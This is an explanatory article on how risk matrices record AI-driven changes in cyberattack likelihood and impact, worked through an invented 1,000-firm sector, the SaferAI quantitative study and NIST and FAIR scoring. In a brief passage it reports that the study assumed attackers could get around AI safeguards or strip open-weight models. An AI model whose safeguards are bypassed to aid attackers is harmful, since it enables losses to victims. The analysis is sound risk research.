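# Do AI Capability Gains Raise the Likelihood of Harm, Its Severity, or Both? Risk Matrices in AI Safety and Security

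## Likelihood, impact and what counts as one event

A risk matrix is a grid for ranking dangers. Its rows are bands of likelihood, its columns are bands of impact (also called severity), and each cell has a rating such as "low" or "very high". Companies use these grids to decide which security problems to fix first, and AI developers assess the dangers of their most capable models by the same two factors. When AI models improve, someone has to update the ratings and decide whether a danger should move along the likelihood axis, the impact axis or both.

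Official warnings differ on whether AI raises only the likelihood of cyberattacks or their impact as well. In November 2026 Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), spoke of a real prospect of "an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents". His reasoning concerned likelihood. According to Poireault (2026), in *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*, Horne argued that AI lets people find and exploit old, neglected vulnerabilities at a scale that was previously impossible, rather than giving them new ways to attack. Two years earlier, the foreword to the NCSC's annual review (2024) described criminals using AI to increase both the "volume and impact" of attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of different cyberattacks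 and also concluded that AI increases both likelihood and impact, with no single factor driving the increase in harm.

Part of this disagreement is about facts, and data on attacks can settle it. The rest arises because assessors count events differently or set different minimum sizes for the losses they include. Two assessors who agree on everything that happened can still record the change differently, one as higher likelihood and the other as greater impact.

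### Risk as a set of scenarios

The standard definition of risk comes from two engineers who drew many of their examples from nuclear power. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer to the first question is a scenario. If s is a scenario, p its probability and x the damage it does, the risk is the whole set of triplets:

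R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" and preferred to say "probability and consequence". Multiplication can give a rare disaster the same score as a smaller, more frequent loss. A yearly 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10 million and a yearly 1-in-25 chance of losing $250,000 both have an expected loss of $10,000 a year, but a firm with $5 million in reserve would survive only the smaller loss.

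They also separated risk from hazard, which is only a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is much riskier in a rowboat than in a liner. A capability gain, meaning an improvement in what AI systems can do whether or not anyone uses it to cause harm, changes the hazard. The resulting risk depends on who uses the new ability and what safeguards are in place. The gain may raise the p of scenarios already on the list, which is Horne's claim, or raise their x, or add new scenarios. For scenarios nobody has thought of, Kaplan and Garrick recommended an "other" category with its own probability. The analyst always has at least one piece of evidence about that category, which is that nothing in it has happened so far.

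A risk matrix is a compressed version of the set. The assessor sorts each p into a likelihood band and each x into an impact band, then reads the rating off the cell. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, traced the rationale for the grid to Kaplan and Garrick's triplets. The rationale fits, but the likelihood and impact categories are older than the 1981 paper and come from military system safety. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977) already treated risk as possible loss expressed through "hazard severity and hazard probability", with word categories for each. McAllister and Turner, in *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, place the first grids in an appendix to the 1984 revision and trace the later one-in-a-million threshold to munitions work, where the number simply seemed unapproachable.

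The compression loses detail. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a guide for safety engineers, neighbouring bands typically differ by a factor of ten, so two risks in the same cell can differ by a factor of 100. The assessor also has to choose one outcome to represent many, since a fire may hurt nobody or kill dozens. Under the 1977 American standard, assessors rated the worst potential consequence. By that rule, a capability gain that makes ordinary attacks more damaging but leaves the worst case the same does not change the impact rating.

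### An invented sector of 1,000 firms

This hypothetical example uses round numbers for easy arithmetic. A sector contains 1,000 similar firms, all exposed to ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Twenty attackers each make 50 attempts a year, and each firm is targeted once. Two percent of the attempts succeed, and a successful attack costs the victim $1 million on average.

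20 attackers × 50 attempts × 2% = 20 successful attacks a year

20 attacks × $1 million = $20 million a year

The second figure is the expected loss, which is the average loss per period. It equals event frequency times average loss per event. For a single firm, the same numbers give a 2% chance of a successful attack and an expected loss of $20,000 a year. Murray and colleagues use the same four factors (attackers, attempts, success and damage) and also express their results as expected damage per year.

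"Likelihood" can mean two things here. One is the frequency of successful attacks, which is 20 a year across the sector. The other is the chance of at least one success in the year, which is already almost 100% for the sector, because if the attempts are independent, the odds that all 1,000 fail are about one in 600 million. If attackers double their attempts, the frequency rises from 20 to 40 but the chance of at least one success barely changes, so an assessor who scores the sector by that chance records no change. The choice of measure matters little when successes are rare. For a single firm, a second attempt raises the yearly chance from 2% to 3.96%, which is also nearly double.

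Kaplan and Garrick used the same two words for a different distinction. To them, a frequency is a measurable result of repeated trials, while a probability is a degree of belief, which can be a belief about a frequency. An analyst who thinks next year is equally likely to have 20 or 60 successful attacks should expect 40, even if attacks have so far gone as they did before. Horne's warning is a belief of this kind. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, noted that software makers were finding and fixing rapidly growing numbers of vulnerabilities but that experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation. The warning may well be right, and a forward-looking assessment should take account of it, but it should not be recorded as a measured increase in attacks.

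The average loss of $1 million also conceals a spread. Suppose losses in the invented sector come in three sizes:

| Loss from one attack | Share of successful attacks | Attacks a year in the sector | One firm's yearly chance of this loss | One firm's yearly chance of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 80% | 16 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| $2 million | 15% | 3 | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| $10 million | 5% | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

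The first two columns show the severity distribution, which is the possible losses from one event and the probability of each. The $10 million attacks are the tail of this distribution, making up one attack in twenty but accounting for half of the expected loss.

The last column is an exceedance curve, which gives the yearly chance of a loss at least as large as each loss size. Kaplan and Garrick called it the risk curve. They built it by ordering the scenarios by damage and adding up probabilities from the worst one, which gives 0.1%, then 0.1% + 0.3% = 0.4%, then 0.4% + 1.6% = 2.0%. They considered this curve to be the risk and the mean too small a concept to replace it. They also recommended a family of curves to show how unsure the analyst is of any one of them. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, likewise describes risk by the probability distribution of outcomes.

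The curve distinguishes two kinds of capability gain that expected loss does not. If AI doubles the number of successful attacks, one firm's chance of losing $10 million or more rises from 0.1% to about 0.2%, and no loss exceeds $10 million. If AI instead doubles the damage from each attack, the chance of losing $10 million or more stays at 0.1%, but that loss is now $20 million. Expected loss per firm is $40,000 a year either way. Which is worse depends on the firm, especially whether it could survive a $20 million loss. Wall criticizes the three questions more generally for leaving out a fourth, which is how the decision-maker feels about the possible outcomes.

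Real incident records are lopsided in the same way. *Quarter Four Cyber Security Insights 2025*, from New Zealand's NCSC, counted 887 minor incidents, 31 routine, 41 moderate and 4 significant in the last quarter of 2025, with none in the two highest categories. The NCSC's *Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents* (2026) then reported three "highly significant" incidents in the first quarter of 2026, the first since the 2021/22 financial year. An analyst estimating the tail from the 2025 records would have had no cases to work with. Three cases after a gap of several years are still too few to show whether the tail has grown.

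### One campaign or 500 attacks

Suppose a single criminal campaign now exploits a weakness that 500 of the 1,000 invented firms share and costs each of them $1 million. A government overseeing the sector would count this as one event with an impact of $500 million, while an insurer covering all the firms would count it as 500 events of ordinary size.

If the campaign comes on top of an average year, the government's register shows 21 events with an average loss of about $24.8 million, while the insurer's shows 520 events with an average loss of $1 million. Both registers total $520 million. Compared with the year before, the government sees a 25-fold jump in impact and almost no change in frequency, while the insurer sees a 26-fold jump in frequency and no change in impact. Neither has made a mistake, but a single firm's risk manager, who counts only attacks on that firm, would agree with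 the insurer that frequency rose and impact did not.

In 2025, the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates the severity of cyber incidents, had to decide whether ransomware attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op were one event or two. Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event* reports that the centre counted them as one because the same group was probably responsible for both, the victims disclosed them at about the same time, and the methods were similar. The centre left out an attack on a third retailer, Harrods, because it knew too little about the cause and impact, although the same group had claimed that attack too. The combined event cost an estimated £270 million to £440 million, according to Retail Systems' *M&S and Co-op cyber attacks deemed Category 2 Systemic Event*. The centre would have recorded two smaller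 events if its criteria for linking attacks had been stricter, or one larger event that included Harrods if they had been looser.

The centre's own grid plots financial impact against the number of affected parties. It has no likelihood axis because it rates events that have already happened. The design is useful to anyone worried about AI-driven campaigns because it shows the number of victims separately, whereas an ordinary matrix would include it in impact.

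Military engineers dealt with the unit problem as early as 1977, when their standard defined each probability word twice, once for a single item and once for a whole fleet. An "occasional" hazard was likely to occur at some time in the life of one item, and would occur several times across the fleet. McAllister and Turner note that one later revision gave numerical bands without a unit, and that the bands in the next applied to an individual item. In the invented sector, the yearly number of successful attacks expected across all firms is 1,000 times the number expected for one firm. A 2% yearly chance for one firm therefore describes the same situation as 20 successful attacks a year for the sector, but many matrices would label the first "unlikely" and the second "frequent".

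The choice of unit can also distort an assessment, whether deliberately or by mistake. The Ministry of Defence guide warns of "accident splitting", in which an assessor defines one safety issue as several accidents, each of which then appears to carry less risk. Entering the 500-firm campaign as 500 separate $1 million attacks is an example. The unit has to stay the same before and after the AI model improves, or the comparison will reflect the change of unit.

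### Counting only losses above a threshold

Many registers leave out small events, as do laws and developer policies that define a catastrophe by a minimum number of deaths or dollars lost. With such a cut-off, growth in the size of losses can raise the number of events counted, even if no more events occur.

If a register for the same invented sector counts only ransomware losses of $3 million or more as events, one attack a year qualifies at the baseline, the $10 million one. If better AI tools then help attackers do 50% more damage per attack, but no more attacks succeed, the three loss sizes become $375,000, $3 million and $15 million, and four attacks a year qualify. The register shows a fourfold rise in frequency and a fall in average impact from $10 million to $6 million, because the three newly counted losses are only $3 million each. An assessor with only this register would conclude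 that attacks had become more common and less severe, although the number of attacks had not changed and each did 50% more damage.

National statistics have the same feature. Britain's NCSC counted 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK: NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents*. The label covers incidents that caused sustained disruption to essential services or affected national security, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The count would rise if there were more attacks with the usual mix of severity, or if the same number of attacks had worse consequences, because more of them would then qualify.

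Slaughter and May put the rise in "highly significant" attacks, a more severe class, at 50%, well below the 129% rise in the broader count. This gap suggests that the mix of severity changed as well as the number of attacks, since more attacks with the same mix should have raised both counts by about the same proportion. The most severe attacks are rare enough for chance to explain some of the gap, though, and neither figure isolates the effect of AI.

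## Splitting a capability gain into attackers, attempts, success and damage

The number of successful attacks can double because more people attack, because the same people attack more often, or because more of their attempts succeed. To separate these causes from each other and from a change in damage, analysts can write the yearly loss as a product of four factors:

yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

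Multiplying the first three gives the number of successful attacks a year, so those factors belong to likelihood. Damage per success belongs to impact.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate the number of attackers and the number of attempts separately because AI can both give more people a reason to attack and speed up those who already do. An expert who had to give one figure for attack volume would need to weigh both effects at once. The paper divides the chance of success further, into the steps of an attack, because most of the information relates to this factor. But experts who estimate narrow steps may each imagine a different attack, and the product of their estimates may then not correspond to any attack that someone would carry out.

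Whether a capability gain is recorded as more success or more damage depends on how the analyst defines success. If AI helps an intruder get from one office computer to the whole network, an analyst who counts any infection as a success will record more damage per success, while one who counts only attacks that lock the main servers will record a higher chance of success. As with the unit of counting, either definition works if the analyst uses it consistently.

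### The invented sector after a capability gain

In the invented sector of 1,000 firms, suppose that better AI tools raise all four factors, none of them by more than double:

| Factor (invented figures) | Before | After | Multiplier | Share of the rise, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 24% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 50 | 100 | 2 | 41% |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5 | 24% |
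| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million | 1.2 | 11% |
| Yearly loss | $20 million | $108 million | 5.4 | 100% |

The 30 attackers now make 3,000 attempts a year, and 3% of them succeed, which gives 90 successful attacks instead of 20. At $1.2 million each, they cause $108 million in damage. Successful attacks are 4.5 times as frequent, and the average damage is 1.2 times as high. A single firm now faces three attempts a year instead of one. If the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one successful attack rises from 2% to 8.7%, and its expected annual loss rises from $20,000 to $108,000.

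How much of the $88 million increase is attributed to each factor depends on the order in which the factors change. The 20% rise in damage per success adds $4 million if it comes first, when the yearly loss is $20 million, but $18 million if it comes last, when the loss has already reached $90 million. Changing each factor alone from the old baseline adds $10 million, $20 million, $10 million and $4 million, for a total of $44 million, or half the increase. The other $44 million comes from the changes multiplying one another, so it can't be assigned to any single factor.

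Logarithms get around this by turning multiplication into addition:

ln 5.4 = ln 1.5 + ln 2 + ln 1.5 + ln 1.2

1.69 = 0.41 + 0.69 + 0.41 + 0.18

Dividing each term by the total gives the shares in the table, which are the same whichever factor changes first. By this measure, likelihood accounts for 89% of the rise and impact for 11%.

The shares measure the proportional change in each factor and are a poor guide to how much a defence would save. If the firms brought attempts back down to 50 per attacker, the yearly loss would fall by $54 million. Bringing damage back to $1 million per attack would save $18 million, and returning either the number of attackers or the chance of success to its earlier level would save $36 million. These four savings total $144 million, which is more than the whole increase, because they overlap. A firm choosing between defences should compare these savings with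 what the defences cost.

### How the SaferAI study estimated the factors

Murray and colleagues, several of them at the non-profit SaferAI, were among the first to try to quantify the four factors for realistic attacks. Each of the nine scenarios in their December 2025 study combines a type of attacker, a type of victim and a method. The attackers range from amateurs (OC1) to top-priority operations by leading states (OC5) on a scale of "operational capacity" from the research organisation RAND.

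| Scenario | Attacker level | Estimated yearly loss with October 2025 AI, against no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | OC1 | Higher (largest rise) |
| Data theft with purchased passwords | OC2 | Higher |
| Stealing and selling network access | OC2 | Higher |
| Flooding a service with traffic | OC3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against small and medium-sized firms | OC3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against large firms | OC3 | Lower |
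| Sabotage of a regional power utility | OC4 | Higher |
| Sabotage of a major power utility | OC4 | Higher |
| Espionage against a defence contractor | OC5 | Lower |

For each scenario, the team first estimated the yearly loss without useful AI. They took the steps of the attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving between its machines. They kept a tactic if failing at it would defeat the attack, and assumed that an attacker must succeed at all the tactics they kept. The chance that the attack succeeds is therefore the product of the chances of success at each tactic, given success at the earlier ones.

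In the scenario of ransomware against smaller firms, the attacker gets in 60% of the time, runs malicious code 50% of the time and gains higher privileges 70% of the time. With six further steps, the product is 6.4%. The other factors required more guesswork. The team started with about 700 criminal affiliates, who rent ransomware from its developers. They then narrowed the group to organised teams that attack firms of this size, both steal and lock data, and break in through software flaws. That left about ten teams. The baseline was:

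10 attackers × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Most of the $0.8 million is recovery cost. The ransom averages $165,000 per victim because the team assumed that 30% of victims pay $550,000 each.

The estimate of 200 attempts shows how an error in one factor can spread to another. The team calculated that a ten-person group could manage about 150 attempts a year. Working backwards from reported successes gave 350, and keeping the group paid and motivated would take 400. Both higher estimates are based on a success rate of about 10%, but the study's own steps give 6.4%. At that rate, the roughly 35 successes behind the estimate of 350 would take almost 550 attempts. The error has a limited effect on the final choice of 200, which relies mainly on the capacity estimate, but the factors are less separate than the formula suggests.

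To estimate what AI adds, the study used two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Cybench has 40 "capture the flag" exercises, security puzzles that the study ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people for finding them. The experts estimated each factor for attackers with full access to an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.

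The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, ransomware against smaller firms. For each factor and difficulty level, they gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons online and revised their figures. This scenario alone required 50 such estimates from each expert, so the team also prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different specialists. These simulated experts covered all nine scenarios, and one human expert checked their output for implausible values.

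The last step was a Monte Carlo simulation, which shows how uncertainty in each factor affects the total. A program picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a spread of possible yearly losses. The team ran the simulation for AI at its October 2025 level and for a hypothetical model that solves even the hardest benchmark tasks.

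### What the study found

Estimated losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios at the October 2025 level. Murray and colleagues divided the changes among the four factors, using the same logarithmic method as in the invented example. The factor that mattered most in one scenario could be unimportant in another, or change in the opposite direction, so they concluded that no single factor drives the increase. Attempts per attacker was never the largest driver. In their explanations, the simulated experts mentioned the risk of attracting the police and the shortage of infrastructure for running more attacks.

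When a factor falls, the logarithm of its multiplier is negative, so the study divides each factor's logarithm by the sum of the absolute values of all the logarithms. If the chance of success doubled and damage halved, their shares would be +50% and −50%, although the yearly loss would not have changed. A reader therefore needs the change in the total as well as the shares.

The study defines three kinds of uplift, the change in attackers' results from having AI. Efficacy uplift is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. Volume uplift is the number of attackers times the attempts each makes with AI, divided by the same product without it. In the invented sector, efficacy uplift is 1.5 and volume uplift is 3. At the October 2025 level, efficacy rose in every scenario except data theft and espionage. Volume rose most in phishing and data theft, and fell in espionage.

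Target uplift is the extent to which AI lets attackers go after larger, richer or better-defended victims. It has no formula. The team looked for it by comparing scenarios with small victims to matching scenarios with large ones. Whether target uplift counts towards likelihood or impact depends on who is assessing the risk. If criminals move from small firms to large ones, a large firm sees more attacks of the usual severity, while a national agency sees the average loss grow.

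For ransomware, the study found no clear sign that attackers moved toward larger victims. The numbers of attackers and successful attacks grew noticeably for smaller victims but only slightly for large ones. The power utility scenarios gave mixed results. More attackers targeted the major utility relative to the regional one, especially with the hypothetical stronger AI, but successful attacks increased less against the major utility.

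Human experts discussing ransomware attacks on smaller firms gave reasons to expect some factors to change more than others. On the number of attackers, several argued that the main barrier to entry is social. The ransomware group LockBit required its affiliates to deposit one bitcoin, and victims are more likely to take a threat seriously when it comes from a known group. Others expected newcomers to work without joining a group, using old ransomware code that anyone can download. Those who doubted that ransoms would change much pointed out that criminals already base their demands on what a company can afford. On recovery costs, some experts expected attackers who got further into a network to do more harm. Others replied that small firms rarely divide up their networks, so an intruder with high privileges can already reach nearly everything.

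The simulated experts' estimates for the same scenario suggest that improvements beyond the October 2025 level would mostly affect the chance of success:

| Factor, ransomware against smaller firms | October 2025 AI: most likely value (5th to 95th percentile) | AI that solves the hardest tasks: most likely value (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
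| Chance of success | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.70 million ($0.28 million to $1.84 million) | $0.76 million ($0.38 million to $1.53 million) |

The success figures are peaks of skewed distributions, so they can be compared with each other but not with the 6.4% baseline. The ranges are wide enough to be consistent with almost any view of which factor matters most. Total yearly loss at the October 2025 level, for example, ranges from about $9 million to $1.7 billion.

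### How much weight the results can bear

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They suggest the results may still help with relative questions, such as which risks to deal with first. Even the relative results have weaknesses, several of which affect the split between likelihood and impact.

One limitation is that the team included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. This selection favoured finding an increase, so the increase in seven of the nine scenarios is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general.

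The simulated experts are a more serious problem. On the scenario that both groups assessed, their probability estimates differed from the human ones by no more than 6% on average and 15% at most. Their estimates of quantities (attackers, attempts and damage) were often lower, by as much as 70%. The human experts predicted much larger increases in total loss, in some comparisons by more than a factor of ten. Eight of the nine scenarios have no human estimates. The finding that attempts per attacker never dominates therefore depends on a method that often gives lower estimates than human experts do for such quantities. The same bias could hide a rise in damage.

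Some results show AI reducing risk. Part of the explanation is substantive, because the simulated experts' reasoning described AI tools of the time as likely to mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Part of it is an artefact of how the study turns ranges into averages. For attackers, attempts and damage, it uses a distribution with this average:

average = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

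Suppose the most likely number of attackers is 10, with a range of 1 to 40, which is close to the study's baseline for smaller-firm ransomware. If the ends of the range are treated as hard limits, the average is 13.5. A simulated expert who thinks AI will raise the number slightly might answer 11, with a range of 8 to 14. The best guess is then 10% higher, but the average falls by almost 20%, to 11, because the new range is narrower and symmetrical. The study reports this pattern in several scenarios where the baseline range was lopsided.

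The same distribution has a fixed upper bound, which limits what we can learn from the study about very large losses. The experts were also estimating average damage, so their ranges cover uncertainty about that average but not the variation between attacks. In the invented sector before the capability gain, the average loss is $1 million, but one successful attack in twenty costs $10 million. If an expert were certain of the average, a simulation built on that answer would never produce a $10 million loss. In the simulated estimates for smaller-firm ransomware, the 95th percentile of recovery cost falls from $1.84 million to $1.53 million as AI gets better. This drop reflects narrower ranges in the experts' answers more than any reduction in the damage attacks cause.

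Murray and colleagues acknowledge in the methodology paper that their approach probably underestimates total risk when losses have heavy tails, meaning that rare, huge losses make up much of the total. They recommend modelling the tail separately. Until someone does, a statement such as "90% confident that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion" describes average annual damage, not the chance that next year's damage will exceed $1 billion.

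### When one factor changes another

Multiplying four separate estimates leaves out any effect one factor has on another. For example, Murray and colleagues say that a higher chance of success would probably attract more attackers, but they did not model this link. If the better odds in the invented sector brought in 40 attackers instead of 30, the yearly loss would be $144 million instead of $108 million. In the logarithmic shares, the extra loss would be counted under the number of attackers, even though the higher chance of success had caused it.

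A rise in one factor can also lower another. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how often attackers exploit one vulnerability before someone fixes it. In the model, a higher exploitation rate does not always increase the expected number of exploits, because attackers could also leave sooner, which keeps the active population small. However, speeding up attack and defence by the same proportion can shift the bottleneck in the defence and make the expected number of exploits unbounded. These results are theoretical and do not show which case holds for real criminals, but they do show that an assessor cannot assume losses will grow in proportion to the exploitation rate.

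Earlier attacks can also make later ones easier. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one AI model used progress that another had already made in a target system, which saved time and money. If the owner only partly repairs such a system, the next attempt may be more likely to succeed than the first. The number of attackers may also grow, as the title suggests, because novices who can run capable agents may attempt attacks that previously required skill.

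The SaferAI team assumed that attackers would adopt AI faster than defenders and left new defences out of its estimates. It also assumed that attackers could use a model's full abilities, either by getting around its safeguards or by altering a freely downloadable model. Both choices push the estimates up. The team suggests adding a fifth multiplier for the chance that an attacker gets access, which would matter more as safeguards improve.

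The method does not work for entirely new attacks. If amateurs never attacked a kind of industrial plant before AI, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and no multiplier can turn zero into a positive number. The logarithmic shares are undefined for the same reason. An assessor has to estimate the new scenario directly and add it to the total.

### Newer AI models and a rival estimate

The study's "current" AI, represented by Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score of 55%, is now well out of date. According to AI World, Anthropic's later model Claude Mythos solved every Cybench task on the first attempt, and Anthropic had already stopped considering the benchmark useful for tracking progress when it released Claude Opus 4.6. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) relays the observation that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

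The BountyBench figure was already old when the study came out. It was the 12.5% score of OpenAI's o3 model with three tries at each task, and the public leaderboard had no results for newer models. The team expected this to make their estimates of AI's effect too low. Their method of placing a model on the difficulty scale was also rough. o3 solved only five tasks, but one of them ranked 41st out of 47 in the team's order from easiest to hardest. Under their conversion rule, o3 could solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder.

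A perfect Cybench score makes it harder to separate likelihood from impact. In the smaller-firm ransomware scenario, the study links damage per attack to Cybench, and the numbers of attackers and attempts to BountyBench. Once Cybench reaches its maximum, the damage estimate cannot rise however much AI improves, while the estimates of attackers and attempts can still rise as long as BountyBench has unsolved tasks. An analyst who applied this scenario to a new AI model might conclude that progress now affects likelihood more than impact, when in fact Cybench could no longer measure the improvement. The team also doubted that either benchmark had much to do with the size of a ransom. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people), although phishing had the largest estimated rise.

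Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes a harder benchmark from the testing company Irregular, with tasks that include running code on a remote machine and reaching a restricted network. RAND recommends tests with active defenders, because existing exercises mostly use passive targets. Replacing the benchmarks would require experts to estimate the factors again, since the existing estimates refer to particular Cybench and BountyBench tasks.

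In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) build on the SaferAI approach but combine attackers and attempts into one figure for volume. Their main cyber calculation increases volume, increases the chance of success for some types of attack, and keeps damage per success fixed. All the additional harm comes from likelihood because the calculation assumes fixed damage, so the result is not evidence that AI leaves impact unchanged. They describe their inputs as illustrative, and their general equation allows damage to change. The SaferAI study did examine damage and found that it contributed to the additional harm in some scenarios.

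The rival model, by Anterola and colleagues, accounts for access to AI more explicitly by multiplying the harm by a number that depends on how a developer releases an AI system. Public access through the developer's service counts as 1, restricted access counts as less than 1, and freely downloadable weights can count as more than 1, since users can copy the system and remove its safeguards. The evidence for these values is the weakest part of their calculation.

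Their choice of baseline also shows why an assessor should report the multiplier separately from the dollar estimate of damage. They use an estimate of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime damage, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound. A hypothetical 20% increase from AI would add $100 billion of harm on the first baseline and $3.3 billion on the second.

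Real attack data could eventually test the estimates. Murray and colleagues propose publishing predictions before controlled studies of how much AI helps attackers, and checking the models against records from security companies. Insurance claims could provide another check, mainly on frequency and damage. One of the SaferAI ransomware models predicts a substantial rise in attacks per group once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and security companies would notice a rise that large. If they don't see one, the model's estimate of attempts is probably too high. The cause of a rise would be harder to establish, because AI models keep improving while the attacks are being counted.

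## Scoring the change in an enterprise risk matrix

After the capability gain, one firm in the invented sector has 5.4 times its previous expected loss. Its rating in a risk register may also rise, depending on the procedure the firm follows and which of many possible losses the assessor writes in the impact column.

### NIST's ratings for attack, success and harm

*Special Publication 800-30* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), last revised in 2012, describes a widely used procedure. The assessor rates the likelihood that someone will start an attack, then the likelihood that the attack will do harm once started. A table combines the two into an overall likelihood. The assessor rates impact separately, and a second table combines it with the overall likelihood to give the risk. Every rating runs from "very low" to "very high".

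Assessors account for an AI gain in their rating of the attacker's capability. They combine that rating with intent and targeting to judge whether an attack will start, and with the firm's weaknesses to judge whether it will succeed. The instructions for the impact column do not mention capability, although an appendix allows attackers' characteristics to affect impact too. An assessor who fills in the form column by column will therefore tend to record better AI as higher likelihood, even if attacks have also become more damaging.

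The gain can also make threats plausible that the firm had ruled out. NIST lets assessors drop an attack if they know of no adversary able to carry it out. That judgement goes out of date when AI improves, and a deleted entry has no rating to raise, so someone has to review the deleted attacks.

NIST's bands also have scores from 0 to 100: 0–4 is very low, 5–20 low, 21–79 moderate, 80–95 high and 96–100 very high. Suppose the invented firm's assessor reads these as percentages. Attempts rise from one a year to three, but an attack was already almost certain, so that rating stays at "very high". The chance that each attempt succeeds rises from 2% to 3%, which is still "very low". The overall likelihood is "low" before and after.

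If the assessor instead uses the same facts to rate the chance that a year's attempts do harm, that chance rises from 2% to 8.7%. The success rating then goes from "very low" to "low", and the overall likelihood from "low" to "moderate". With a "moderate" impact, the firm's risk rating also rises from "low" to "moderate". NIST allows assessors to consider frequency once an attack is almost certain, but its scale for deliberate attacks lists no frequencies, unlike its scale for accidents, which goes up to more than 100 a year.

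The final table is less sensitive to likelihood than to impact. Raising impact by one band changes the risk rating in 14 of the 20 possible cases, while raising likelihood by one band changes it in only 8. The rows for "high" and "very high" likelihood are identical, so moving an attack from one to the other never changes its rating. Because the form encourages scoring AI gains as increases in likelihood, those gains are less likely to change the final rating.

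### FAIR's frequencies and dollar amounts

FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* identifies an error in the table that combines the two likelihoods. If attacks on a website are "moderately" likely and almost certain to succeed, the table gives a "high" likelihood of a successful attack. But a successful attack cannot be more likely than an attack. Seven of the table's 25 cells have this fault. If AI makes a rare kind of attack almost certain to succeed, the table will overstate how often the firm will suffer one.

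In its defence, NIST could cite a footnote in which it describes its likelihoods as scores based on judgement, not strict probabilities. The FAIR Institute replies that the objection still holds unless "moderate" means different things in different tables. The institute promotes a competing method, but it is right about the cells, which anyone can check.

That competing method is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which uses estimated quantities in place of words. Threat event frequency is how often someone attacks. Vulnerability is the chance that an attack causes a loss, not a flaw in a piece of software as in ordinary security usage. Their product is the loss event frequency, and multiplying that by the loss magnitude gives the expected loss. For the invented firm after the capability gain:

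3 attempts a year × 3% = 0.09 loss events a year

0.09 × $1.2 million = $108,000 a year

FAIR's threat event frequency combines the number of attackers with the number of attempts each one makes. FAIR's other two quantities match the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success.

NIST has itself moved towards this approach. Its report *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) cites version 3.0.1 of the Open FAIR taxonomy and recommends ranges and simulations. In one example, a hospital system has a 70% chance of being a target and a 30% chance that the attack succeeds. The chance of a successful attack is therefore 21%, and a loss of $1.3 million to $2.5 million gives an exposure of $273,000 to $525,000. If AI raised the chance of success to 45%, the exposure would rise by half, to between about $410,000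 and $788,000, even though 30% and 45% are both "moderate" on NIST's verbal scale.

Numerical estimates can still understate uncertainty. Quinn and colleagues describe a payroll system with a 50–70% chance of attack and a loss of $1.7 million to $2.4 million, and give its exposure as $1.02 million to $1.44 million. They vary the loss but hold the chance at 60%. Varying both gives a range of $0.85 million to $1.68 million, which is about twice as wide.

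The same report refers assessors who prefer verbal ratings back to the risk table in *Special Publication 800-30*. NIST's risk management page, updated in July 2026, lists no revision of that publication among its announcements. It does list a 2025 concept paper on controls for securing AI systems, but that paper is about protecting a firm's own AI rather than rating attackers who use AI.

### CVSS and EPSS scores for software flaws

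Security teams also score individual software flaws. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will exploit it in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains both.

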